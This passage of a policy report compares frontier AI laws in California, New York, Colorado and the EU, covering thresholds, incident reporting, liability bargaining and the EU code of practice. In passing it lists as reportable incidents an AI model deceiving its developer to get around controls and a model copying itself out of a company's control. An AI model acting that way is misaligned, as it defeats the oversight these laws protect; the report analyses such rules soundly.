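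The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on a company's spending on computing power, which would have covered well-funded startups with little revenue. Bores still argued that the result proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". But the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) was pleased that the two laws were now mostly the same, because companies would face less "patchwork policy".

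Hochul signed the promised amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares them with the original law provision by provision. The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also require large developers to register with the new office, disclose certain owners and pay a share of its running costs.

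Sources disagree about when New York dropped independent audits and special protection for whistleblowers. Cooley attributes both cuts to the March amendments, but MultiState reports that legislators made them before passing the bill in June 2025. MultiState's account is more convincing because it includes Bores's explanation that New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

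New York will receive incident reports sooner than California, but the sponsors gave up some of the most useful ones. The version that passed in June would have required developers to report a stolen model if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The final law copies California's definition, so a theft counts only if it causes death or injury, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

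The new office could matter more in the long run because it can write rules to implement the law, which explicitly allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". California's agencies have no comparable power. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". He had a good case on deadlines, fines and rulemaking, but California's law, unlike New York's, specifically protects whistleblowers in AI companies.

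| Issue | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money threshold for full duties | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing power | Revenue over $500 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Yearly, in the bill as introduced | None |
| Release of unsafe models | No ban | No ban | Banned | No ban |
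| Safety plan | Described "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" risks | Safety and security protocol | How the developer "handles" risks, in detail |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Theft of a model | Always reportable | Only if it causes death or injury | If it clearly raises the risk of critical harm | Only if it causes death or injury |
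| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks | Employees and contractors, in the bill as introduced | No special protection |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Updating the rules | Attorney general can redefine who is covered | State department advises the legislature | No such power | New office can write rules |

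### Why both laws use revenue

All of these bills use the same computing threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, but they combine it with different dollar thresholds. The amount of computation used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it in advance. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but almost nothing about whether its model is dangerous.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have applied in full to a startup that has raised $2 billion from investors, earns $50 million a year, and spends $150 million on computing power to train a model above the threshold. The July version of SB 53 would not have applied, because the startup earns less than $100 million. Under the final laws, such a startup must report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, such as its intended uses, but it does not have to write a safety framework or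 publish risk assessments.

The September changes to SB 53 therefore exempted a developer with $300 million in revenue from the full set of duties, but gave one with $50 million some basic duties that it would not have had in July. At least for incident reports, the final version may be a better compromise than the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million suggests.

Both sides objected to the revenue threshold. New York's sponsors wanted to cover Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenues, and smaller models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained to imitate it. California's trade groups also pointed to a Chinese developer, DeepSeek, and asked for a threshold based on the risk of each model. Revenue is much easier to check. Under a risk-based threshold, a company would have to test a model for danger to find out whether the law required that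 testing.

A high revenue threshold also reduces the number of opponents. Startups and their investors had been among the loudest critics of SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies that SB 53 would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Legislators chose thresholds that were easy to check and that few companies would exceed, although both Newsom and his expert group had warned against judging danger by size.

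### Compliance since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act follows a year later. Large developers in California must now keep a framework on their websites and publish a report with each new frontier model. They can include the report in the model card, a technical document that many already published. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic also had frameworks before the law passed, so having one now is weak evidence that SB 53 changed their behaviour. Better evidence would be a developer keeping an expensive commitment after a competitor had released a similar model without making the same commitment.

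California's first official figures on incidents are due by January 1, 2027. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish a summary that combines the reports and leaves out the companies' names. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests. The attorney general must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports on the same schedule. New York's first report is not due until January 2028.

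Even then, a low number of incidents will be hard to interpret. Nearly all the categories require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophic risk caused harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Early reports are most likely to come from this category, but they depend on developers noticing the deception and judging it serious enough to report.

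Outsiders can look for breaches by comparing a company's conduct with its framework. Vague frameworks make this difficult, and companies can redact trade secrets and security details. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the redacted passages, but SB 53 gives the state no such right, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for a breach, because neither state's law includes a private right of action.

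Both laws could also lose force if federal efforts to override them succeed. For now, other states can still adopt requirements that these two laws left out, such as independent audits. MultiState predicted in January 2026 that safety advocates would keep pressing for audits, and Illinois adopted an audit requirement later that year.

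## Colorado: a law passed first and negotiated for two years afterwards

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed an AI bill in May 2024 despite having doubts about it and asked for changes afterwards, whereas New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act before signing it. The Colorado law dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing, not with catastrophic risk. It matters here because businesses, technology companies, unions and consumer groups repeatedly failed to agree on how to change it, then agreed unanimously in March 2026.

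### What the 2024 Act required

The law, SB 24-205, separated developers, which make or sell an AI system, from deployers, which use it to make decisions about people. For example, a software firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a developer, and a college that uses the program to choose whom to interview is a deployer. The law required both to use reasonable care with "high-risk" systems, according to Byte Back (2026). It also required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination, tell consumers about their systems, and report discrimination to the attorney general, who could seek up to $20,000 per violation.

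Technology companies said the detailed disclosures would force AI developers to leave the state. Some employers and schools feared that appeals would take up most of their staff's time, because the law seemed to let people appeal automated decisions without limit. Polis shared some of these concerns. When he signed the bill, he described it as a "complex compliance regime" that legislators should amend, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

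Within a month Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, signed a letter promising to revise the law. By signing the bill, Polis had given up his veto, his best means of demanding changes. The Act would take effect in February 2026 unless the legislature passed something else, so its supporters could in principle refuse every amendment. But Rodriguez and Weiser, who would enforce the Act, had promised to change it, so opponents had good reason to hold out for better terms.

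### The failures of spring and August 2025

Rodriguez led a task force that tried to agree on amendments for the 2025 session. He dropped the resulting bill when few participants supported it. According to xAI's (2026) complaint against the law, Polis, Weiser, three members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked the legislature in May to delay the Act until January 2027. That attempt also failed.

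Polis put the Act on the agenda again in August, when he called a special session mainly to close a $750 million state budget gap. Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone sponsored one bill, and Representative Michael Carter ran a competing one with industry support. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that there was at times shouting in the halls outside both chambers.

On Sunday night, August 24, leading Democrats told their colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. By Monday morning the deal was failing, mainly because of disagreement over how developers and deployers would share liability when an AI system discriminated. The proposal would have made them jointly and severally liable, so a victim could have collected all the damages from either one.

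Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 and finds the software firm 30% at fault and the employer 70%. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can demand the full $100,000 from the software firm, which must then try to recover $70,000 from the employer. If each company instead owes only its own share and the employer is bankrupt, the applicant gets $30,000. The rule therefore determines whether the victim or the other defendant bears the loss when one defendant cannot pay. Software firms had particular reason to worry because they may have many customers and little control over what those customers do.

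Rodriguez blamed the technology companies. He told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators "came together" but "big tech" objected to the liability. Titone thought the companies had also demanded too much influence over the drafting.

Business groups objected to the proposal itself. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the liability provision "harmful" and warned of higher legal risks for all businesses, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the deal "fell short" and asked for clearer, more practical rules. The Chamber represents many companies that buy AI systems as well as some that make them, so its opposition suggests that Rodriguez exaggerated how united everyone else was.

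Rodriguez also complained that the technology industry would "rather return to SB24-205" than accept the compromise. Rejecting it made sense if companies expected the legislature to delay the 2024 Act, which it did. On Monday, Rodriguez replaced his bill's text with a postponement of the Act to June 30, 2026, which gave the companies a delay without requiring anything in return. The Colorado Technology Association welcomed the extra time. Titone took her name off the bill, saying she would not support "kicking the can down the road".

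### The closed working group

In October 2025 Polis chose a new group to find a solution. It met in private, unlike a federal negotiated rulemaking committee. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that business and technology groups were often on the opposite side from civil rights and labour groups. Educators and lawyers also took part.

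The members met more often after the legislature returned in January. The Act would take effect on June 30, but the regular session ended in May, so they had only a few months to produce a bill that legislators could pass. In March, Polis announced that all the members supported a draft bill.

The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), settled the liability dispute by dividing responsibility according to relative fault. A developer would be liable only if the deployer had used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. In the college example, the software firm could share the blame if its program discriminated while ranking applicants, but not if the college used it to set salaries without the firm's agreement. The draft also generally barred companies from using contracts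 to make business partners pay for the companies' own discrimination, as a large software firm might do with its customers.

The draft gave private parties no new right to sue, and only the attorney general could enforce the new duties. But people could still sue over discrimination under existing state law, and complying with the new rules would not be a defence.

A company accused of a violation would have 90 days to fix it and avoid civil penalties, unless it had broken the law knowingly or repeatedly. Someone who lost a job, a loan or another covered opportunity could ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer would have to be trained, examine the underlying evidence and have the authority to overrule the system. The phrase "commercially reasonable" was a response to the fear of unlimited appeals, but a company could also use it as an excuse to refuse a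 review that it considers too expensive.

Loren Furman, who leads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and sat on the group, was particularly pleased with the liability rules and the bar on new private lawsuits, which had both been priorities for business.

### What disappeared from the 2024 Act

Legislators introduced the group's proposal as SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, with a few changes. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) shortens the time to fix a violation from 90 days to 60 and ends that right in 2030. These changes favoured consumers, but they were small compared with what the 2024 Act had lost:

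- the duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination;
- the requirement to run a risk-management programme;
- impact assessments of high-risk systems;
- notices to the attorney general about discrimination;
- detailed disclosures about a system's risk of discriminating.

Deployers must now tell people that an automated system will help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role and how the person can correct inaccurate personal data or ask for a review. Developers must give deployers information about a system's uses, training data and known limitations. Most health-care decisions are exempt, and so are insurers that already follow another Colorado law on algorithms.

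The new law does less than the 2024 Act to reveal discrimination, although discrimination is easier to measure than catastrophic risk. An analyst can compare how often a hiring tool recommends equally qualified men and women. The 2024 Act would have required companies to look for such problems. Under the new law, a rejected applicant learns that a tool influenced the decision, but not how it treated other applicants, so she may be unable to notice a pattern.

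Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on the chances given to companies to fix violations. The reports will track how active the state is, but not whether discrimination has fallen. The reporting requirement also expires in 2030.

### The votes and the reactions

The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 on May 7, and the House passed it 57 to 6 two days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate accepted the House's changes on May 12, again 34 to 1, and Polis signed the bill on May 14. Titone and Carter, who had backed rival bills in August, co-sponsored it.

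Rodriguez said that "everybody lost and everybody won," according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). He would have liked more consumer protection. At the signing, he called his 2024 law "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)).

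The Colorado Technology Association called the bill "a more balanced path forward". The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labour and consumer groups, called it "a good first step". Its spokesperson, Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO, was encouraged that there was now a path to hold developers accountable for discrimination.

Representative Javier Mabrey was much less satisfied. He said the bill did "nowhere near enough" to protect people from systems that even their makers sometimes do not understand. He voted for it because he thought some regulation was better than none, but he wants consumers to be able to sue and promised to bring the issue back.

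### xAI's lawsuit and the federal government

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block the 2024 Act, arguing that it was unconstitutional. The US Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. It was the first time the department had intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the Act would require companies to prevent their products from unintentionally disadvantaging people of a particular race or sex, and that it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. SB 26-189 drops the duty to prevent unintentional disadvantage, which probably makes the new law harder to attack on that ground.

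Attorney General Weiser and xAI jointly asked the court to pause enforcement of the Act, and the court agreed on April 27. Under the order, the attorney general cannot act on violations of the Act, or of a law replacing it, that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling.

The working group reached its agreement before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain the agreement, though it may help explain why the bill then passed in less than two weeks. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) links the federal intervention to a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The members therefore knew for the last few months of their talks that the federal government might challenge the Act.

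### Better bargaining or weaker outside options?

Unlike the special session, which had five days, the working group had about five months and could try out concessions in private. It also found a better answer to the liability dispute, which was partly a conflict between the companies that sell AI systems and those that buy them. Dividing damages by fault protects a developer from paying for a customer's misuse, and the limit on shifting liability by contract protects the customer. Consumer groups got a clearer way to hold developers responsible under existing discrimination law.

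But the agreement was much closer to what industry had wanted than the 2024 Act was, probably mostly because consumer groups' alternative to a deal had weakened. In principle, they could reject any deal and let the Act take effect, but the legislature had already postponed it once, and both the governor and the attorney general wanted to change it.

Suppose consumer groups value the original Act at 10 points and the compromise at 4, and would get nothing if the legislature delayed or gutted the Act. They should accept the compromise once they think the Act has less than a 40% chance of surviving. By early 2026, they could reasonably have put the chance below 40%. They could then sincerely support the compromise while still thinking the original law was better.

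Claims that the Act was driving companies away added to the pressure. In February 2026 the data-analysis company Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami, and critics blamed the Act. The evidence for that is weak. The Act had not taken effect, legislators were already rewriting it, and it covered companies operating in Colorado wherever they were based, so moving would not in itself have freed Palantir from it. The move may still have worried legislators, who could not easily tell whether other companies would follow.

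Industry's prospects without a deal had also worsened. In August 2025, companies could expect to get a delay easily if talks failed. In March 2026, if talks failed again, they would have had only weeks to get a second delay before the Act took effect, or would have had to hope that a court would block it. That gave them some reason to settle, and may explain why they accepted any new duties at all. Still, the consumer side gave way on joint liability, the issue that had broken the August deal.

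### From the agreement to the rules

The unanimous agreement left important details to the attorney general, and the same groups are now arguing over them. Weiser's office published draft rules on August 11, 2026, revised them on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. It must adopt the final rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect.

The law applies only if a system "materially influences" a decision, and one dispute is over when that happens. Suppose a bank's software recommends rejecting a loan, and a loan officer reads the recommendation and rejects the loan. The October draft presumes that the software influenced the decision, though the bank can rebut this, for example by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber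 of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful officer may agree with accurate software. But without some presumption, a bank could escape the law by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends, and a rejected borrower could hardly prove what the officer was thinking.

Crenshaw also complains that the attorney general's office has not estimated what the rules would cost businesses. The Chamber wants at least 12 months to comply after the final rules come out, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar requests from technology and banking groups. Weiser's office kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding. Weiser leaves office in January because of term limits, so his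 successor will decide how strictly to enforce the law.

Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the rules but warned that deployers could use many of them to avoid responsibility.

Even after the cuts, Colorado's law is broader than California's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California exempts many smaller businesses and covers only systems that substantially replace human judgment. Colorado has no exemption based on size and also covers systems that assist a person. But the legislature gave the Department of Law only $46,190 to carry out the law in its first budget year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

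*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state was still barred from enforcing the law in October. If the court has not ruled on an injunction by January 1, companies will have to comply with a law that the attorney general cannot yet enforce. The order barring enforcement appears to protect them from later penalties for violations in the meantime.

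## The European Union: a code of practice drafted with a thousand participants

Colorado's legislature left the details of its AI law to the attorney general, and the European Union delegated the details of its AI Act on a larger scale. The Act came into force in August 2024, and 13 independent experts then wrote the code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. About 1,000 people took part. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on July 10, 2025. Companies can refuse to sign it, but they still have to obey the Act.

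### Why the Act left the details to a code

Developers of general-purpose models must document them and follow a policy on copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks of widespread harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights, that are specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

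The Act gives few details on how to do this. As Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance*, detailed rules might have been obsolete before they took effect, while vague ones would have left companies unsure what was required. European standards bodies normally fill such gaps, but they can take years. Because the duties would apply from August 2, 2025, the code served as a faster substitute.

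According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign and follow the code face less paperwork and get more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. However, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), following the code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to find its own way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

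Stalling was also less attractive than it had been for advertisers in the Do Not Track talks. If the code was not ready by August 2025, the Commission's AI Office could write the rules itself, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, and barred anyone with a financial interest. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047 in California. They ran four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and reducing them through company governance.

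An opening consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) recounts. They received 354 responses to the first and 336 to the second. They finished the code about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of May 2.

The chairs wrote the text and the participants commented on it, so no participant had a veto, as members of a US negotiated rulemaking committee do. Industry made up roughly 20% of the participants. The rest included groups worried about catastrophic risk, consumer and human rights groups, and copyright holders. CSIS found that these groups generally wanted stricter duties, while companies called many of the proposals unworkable or beyond the scope of the Act. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

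### What changed between the drafts

| Issue | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every company must assess | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | The same, with automated AI research as part of loss of human oversight | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
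| Outside evaluation before release | Outside experts confirm key results, especially for severe risks | Companies need it if they cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or if they lack expertise | Companies need it unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator |
| Acceptable risk | Companies set tiers, including one that is intolerable without safeguards | Companies set tiers, on a common scale where possible | Companies set their own measurable tiers, based on what a model can do |
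| Key performance indicators | None yet | More than 40, about half with numerical targets | None |

The drafters never settled on a common limit for acceptable risk. In the first draft, they asked participants what the risk tiers should be and whether a consensus was forming. The second draft would have required companies to make their tiers comparable where possible. The final code dropped that requirement, so two companies can comply while accepting different levels of risk.

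Participants disagreed more sharply about outside evaluation. Developers told the drafters that there were too few qualified evaluators and that a strict duty could in effect become a government approval requirement. Other participants wanted compulsory testing before every release. As a compromise, the second draft exempted models similar to ones already on the European market if the developer had enough expertise to assess them. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves.

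### The key performance indicators

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained the most direct attempt to make compliance measurable. It attached "potential" indicators to many of a company's commitments. Among the targets were these:

- The company defines an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks it identifies.
- At least 80% of the evaluations it uses for the highest risk tier are state of the art.
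- Someone has reproduced the results of 50% of the evaluations for that tier.
- Larger companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work.
- For the highest tier, engineers spend 75% as many hours drawing out a model's full abilities as they spend on the company's largest non-safety project.

A regulator could have checked some of these figures quickly and compared companies. The indicators measured how complete, careful or expensive a company's safety work was, but none measured how much risk remained.

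Some would also have been easy to manipulate. Suppose a company uses 12 evaluations for its most serious risks and 8 of them are state of the art. That is 67%, so it misses the target. If it drops two outdated evaluations from its report, it passes with 8 out of 10, despite providing less evidence. The draft defined "state of the art" by what most AI safety researchers would accept, so companies and regulators could disagree about nearly every test. Another indicator was a positive result from a review that the company's own staff could carry out.

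Industry objected to the targets for engineering hours. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that they would lock in current methods instead of rewarding better ones. The objection is strong because a company that automated its testing could do more of it in fewer hours and still fall short of the targets. But the targets did address a real problem, because testers who make little effort can miss a dangerous ability that a determined criminal would find. CSIS thought that responsible companies should have no trouble with the commitment behind the targets, which was to put roughly as much effort into this work as into their leading non-safety research.

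In March 2025 the chairs dropped every indicator and told participants not to expect any in the final code. They explained only that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They had always been wary of proxies, and the second draft warned against using them unnecessarily.

The reports that replaced the indicators contain more useful information. A company has to give the AI Office all the evaluation results that matter for understanding a model's systemic risks, and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. But the AI Office's staff have to judge whether all this is good enough, so their skill matters much more than it would have with numerical targets. The chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned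 that it would struggle to recruit the best experts without higher pay and faster hiring.

### Industry's objections

The drafters accepted some complaints about the burden. The first draft had companies review their safety frameworks once a year, and the second every six months. Industry objected in its paper that six-monthly reviews would take safety engineers away from research to write redundant documents. The final code returns to a review every 12 months, or sooner if something important changes. Companies must still update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model and its abilities have not changed.

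Smaller developers worried instead about the burden of compliance. The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, thought complying with the safety section would take significant money and staff even after some concessions to small firms. The chairs answered that the section should cover only the 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models, and that small firms among them could write shorter reports.

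The Act's computing threshold may not keep the group that small. Soder and Prović counted about 33 models above it in July 2025. One company can have several models, so this count doesn't prove the chairs' figure wrong. But the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would be above the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for companies to show that a model does not belong in the group.

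Companies also feared for their trade secrets. The unsigned paper objected to disclosing each stage of a model's training and how its design departs from standard practice. The drafters relied mainly on confidentiality to address this concern. Under the final safety chapter, the AI Office receives full reports and must protect them, while companies publish only summaries, and only as necessary. This gives outsiders somewhat less access than the second draft, which would have had companies publish the actual frameworks and reports with sensitive parts removed.

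The third complaint was that the drafters were inventing duties that the Act did not contain, and industry pointed to outside evaluation in particular. The drafters replied that the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, supported outside testing in some cases. They added that companies could reject an evaluator's advice and need not submit their reports before a model went on sale, so a release would not need anyone's approval. CSIS broadly supported the code but agreed with the companies on another point. The second draft would have made some developers require their business customers to test models to the developers' own standard, which CSIS considered a new duty that went beyond the Act.

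Opposition continued after these changes. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper, welcomed several improvements but still described some provisions as too complex or outside the Act's scope.

### Civil society's objections

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance group. They thought the Commission had come to treat big companies' signatures as proof of success. A company bound by the Act could therefore still get concessions by threatening not to sign the code.

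The chairs had disclosed the workshops for developers from the beginning and needed to know what was technically possible, but neither fact justifies showing a late draft only to some participants. In their closing statement, the chairs did not respond to the accusation, but said that the safety chapter drew on feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts and had required "difficult trade-offs".

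Human rights groups objected that the drafts made too much optional. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) counted 30 uses of phrases like "are encouraged" in the second draft and asked for firm requirements. It also wanted the code to name large-scale violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk. The drafters instead removed large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list.

The drafters relied partly on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most capable models, whereas much weaker models can also discriminate. They also favoured risks that a developer can assess by studying its own model, and discrimination often depends on how a customer uses the model. But the same definition expressly mentions harm to fundamental rights, so CAIDP also had a basis in the Act. As a compromise, the final code requires companies to consider whether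 their models create other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but largely lets them decide whether such a risk is serious enough to analyse.

Protections for whistleblowers also became weaker. The second draft listed them in detail, while the final code mostly refers to an existing EU directive. Soder and Prović doubt that the directive covers employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The chairs asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for anonymous reports.

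### How the final safety chapter works

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it takes these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that sets out its risk tiers, the safeguards each tier calls for, and when it expects its models to reach the next tier. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.
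2. It identifies the risks. It always includes the four compulsory ones and looks for others, then describes how each could lead to harm.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, gathering other evidence, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
4. It compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin for abilities that the tests may have missed and safeguards that may fail.
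5. If the risk is unacceptable, it holds the model back, restricts it or withdraws it. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before going ahead.
6. It sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The office can allow an extra 15 business days for the full report if the company provides a shorter one immediately.
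7. It keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents.

Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it can complete 50% of a set of expert hacking tasks. It allows a margin of 10 percentage points, so anything above 40% counts as unacceptable. Its new model scores 45%. The company has to add safeguards, such as limiting access to vetted customers, and then show that the risk is now acceptable. This does restrict releases, but the company chose both the 50% and the margin. The AI Office can challenge those choices, though the code gives it no standard figure to enforce.

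After releasing a model, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one. Companies may not sue or otherwise punish evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

The deadline for a first incident report is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A breach includes the theft of a model, or a model copying itself out of the company's control. Unlike in California and New York, companies must report a theft even if nobody has been hurt.

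### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. It was also worried about trade secrets and departures from EU copyright law.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. For a bargain over catastrophic risk this is encouraging, since xAI accepted the strictest chapter and rejected the ones about other things.

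Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Meta had announced its refusal in February, months before the chairs finished the text. They see this as evidence that signing had become a political signal, especially after President Trump criticised European rules on technology. Meta could also have been reacting to the second draft, which contained more prescriptive measures than the final code. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories either.

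### Enforcement and the delay of other parts of the Act

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, as Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, noted in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

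By December 2026 the Commission had held its powers over newer models for only four months, too short a time to show whether it will use them against a large company. Outsiders can compare the published frameworks with the code, but they can't see the full reports, so they can find missing promises more easily than broken ones. The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. It may clear up vague terms, but it also gives companies a regular chance to influence how their regulator interprets the code.

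In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to choose between job applicants. Those duties were due to begin that August. The agreement left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

### Did the binding law produce more than the American talks?

The code includes outside evaluation and a commitment not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, neither of which the laws in California and New York require. The possible penalties are also far larger. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million under the AI Act, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

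The law probably explains much of the difference. Unlike the companies in the American privacy talks, Meta could not avoid new duties by walking away. For most other developers, signing was the easier way to meet duties they already had.

The chairs had other advantages besides the law. They could write the text without every company's consent, and much of it was already familiar to the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the third draft drew largely on the companies' existing safety practices and international promises. Soder and Prović likewise see the code as giving legal weight to principles that governments and developers had already accepted, such as those in the Seoul commitments. Companies may have signed partly because the final text required few expensive changes.

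The law also did not produce an agreed measure of risk. Although the drafters had a legal deadline, hundreds of experts and the threat of fines behind them, they gave up the numerical indicators and let each company define acceptable risk. The threat of fines depends on politics too. After the 2026 delay, developers have some reason to hope that lawmakers will also soften the rules for general-purpose models, and a company that expects this will be slower to spend money on complying.

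## The US Congress: offers to trade state preemption for federal safety rules, 2025–2026

The European Union passed its AI Act first and negotiated the details afterwards. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so the parties in Washington are still bargaining over whether to have one and what industry should get for accepting it. In 2025, Republican leaders proposed suspending state AI laws without creating federal safety rules. The three leading bills as of December 2026 would create strict federal rules and leave stronger state laws in force. Congress has passed none of the proposals made in between.

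### The 2025 moratorium and the Blackburn–Cruz compromise

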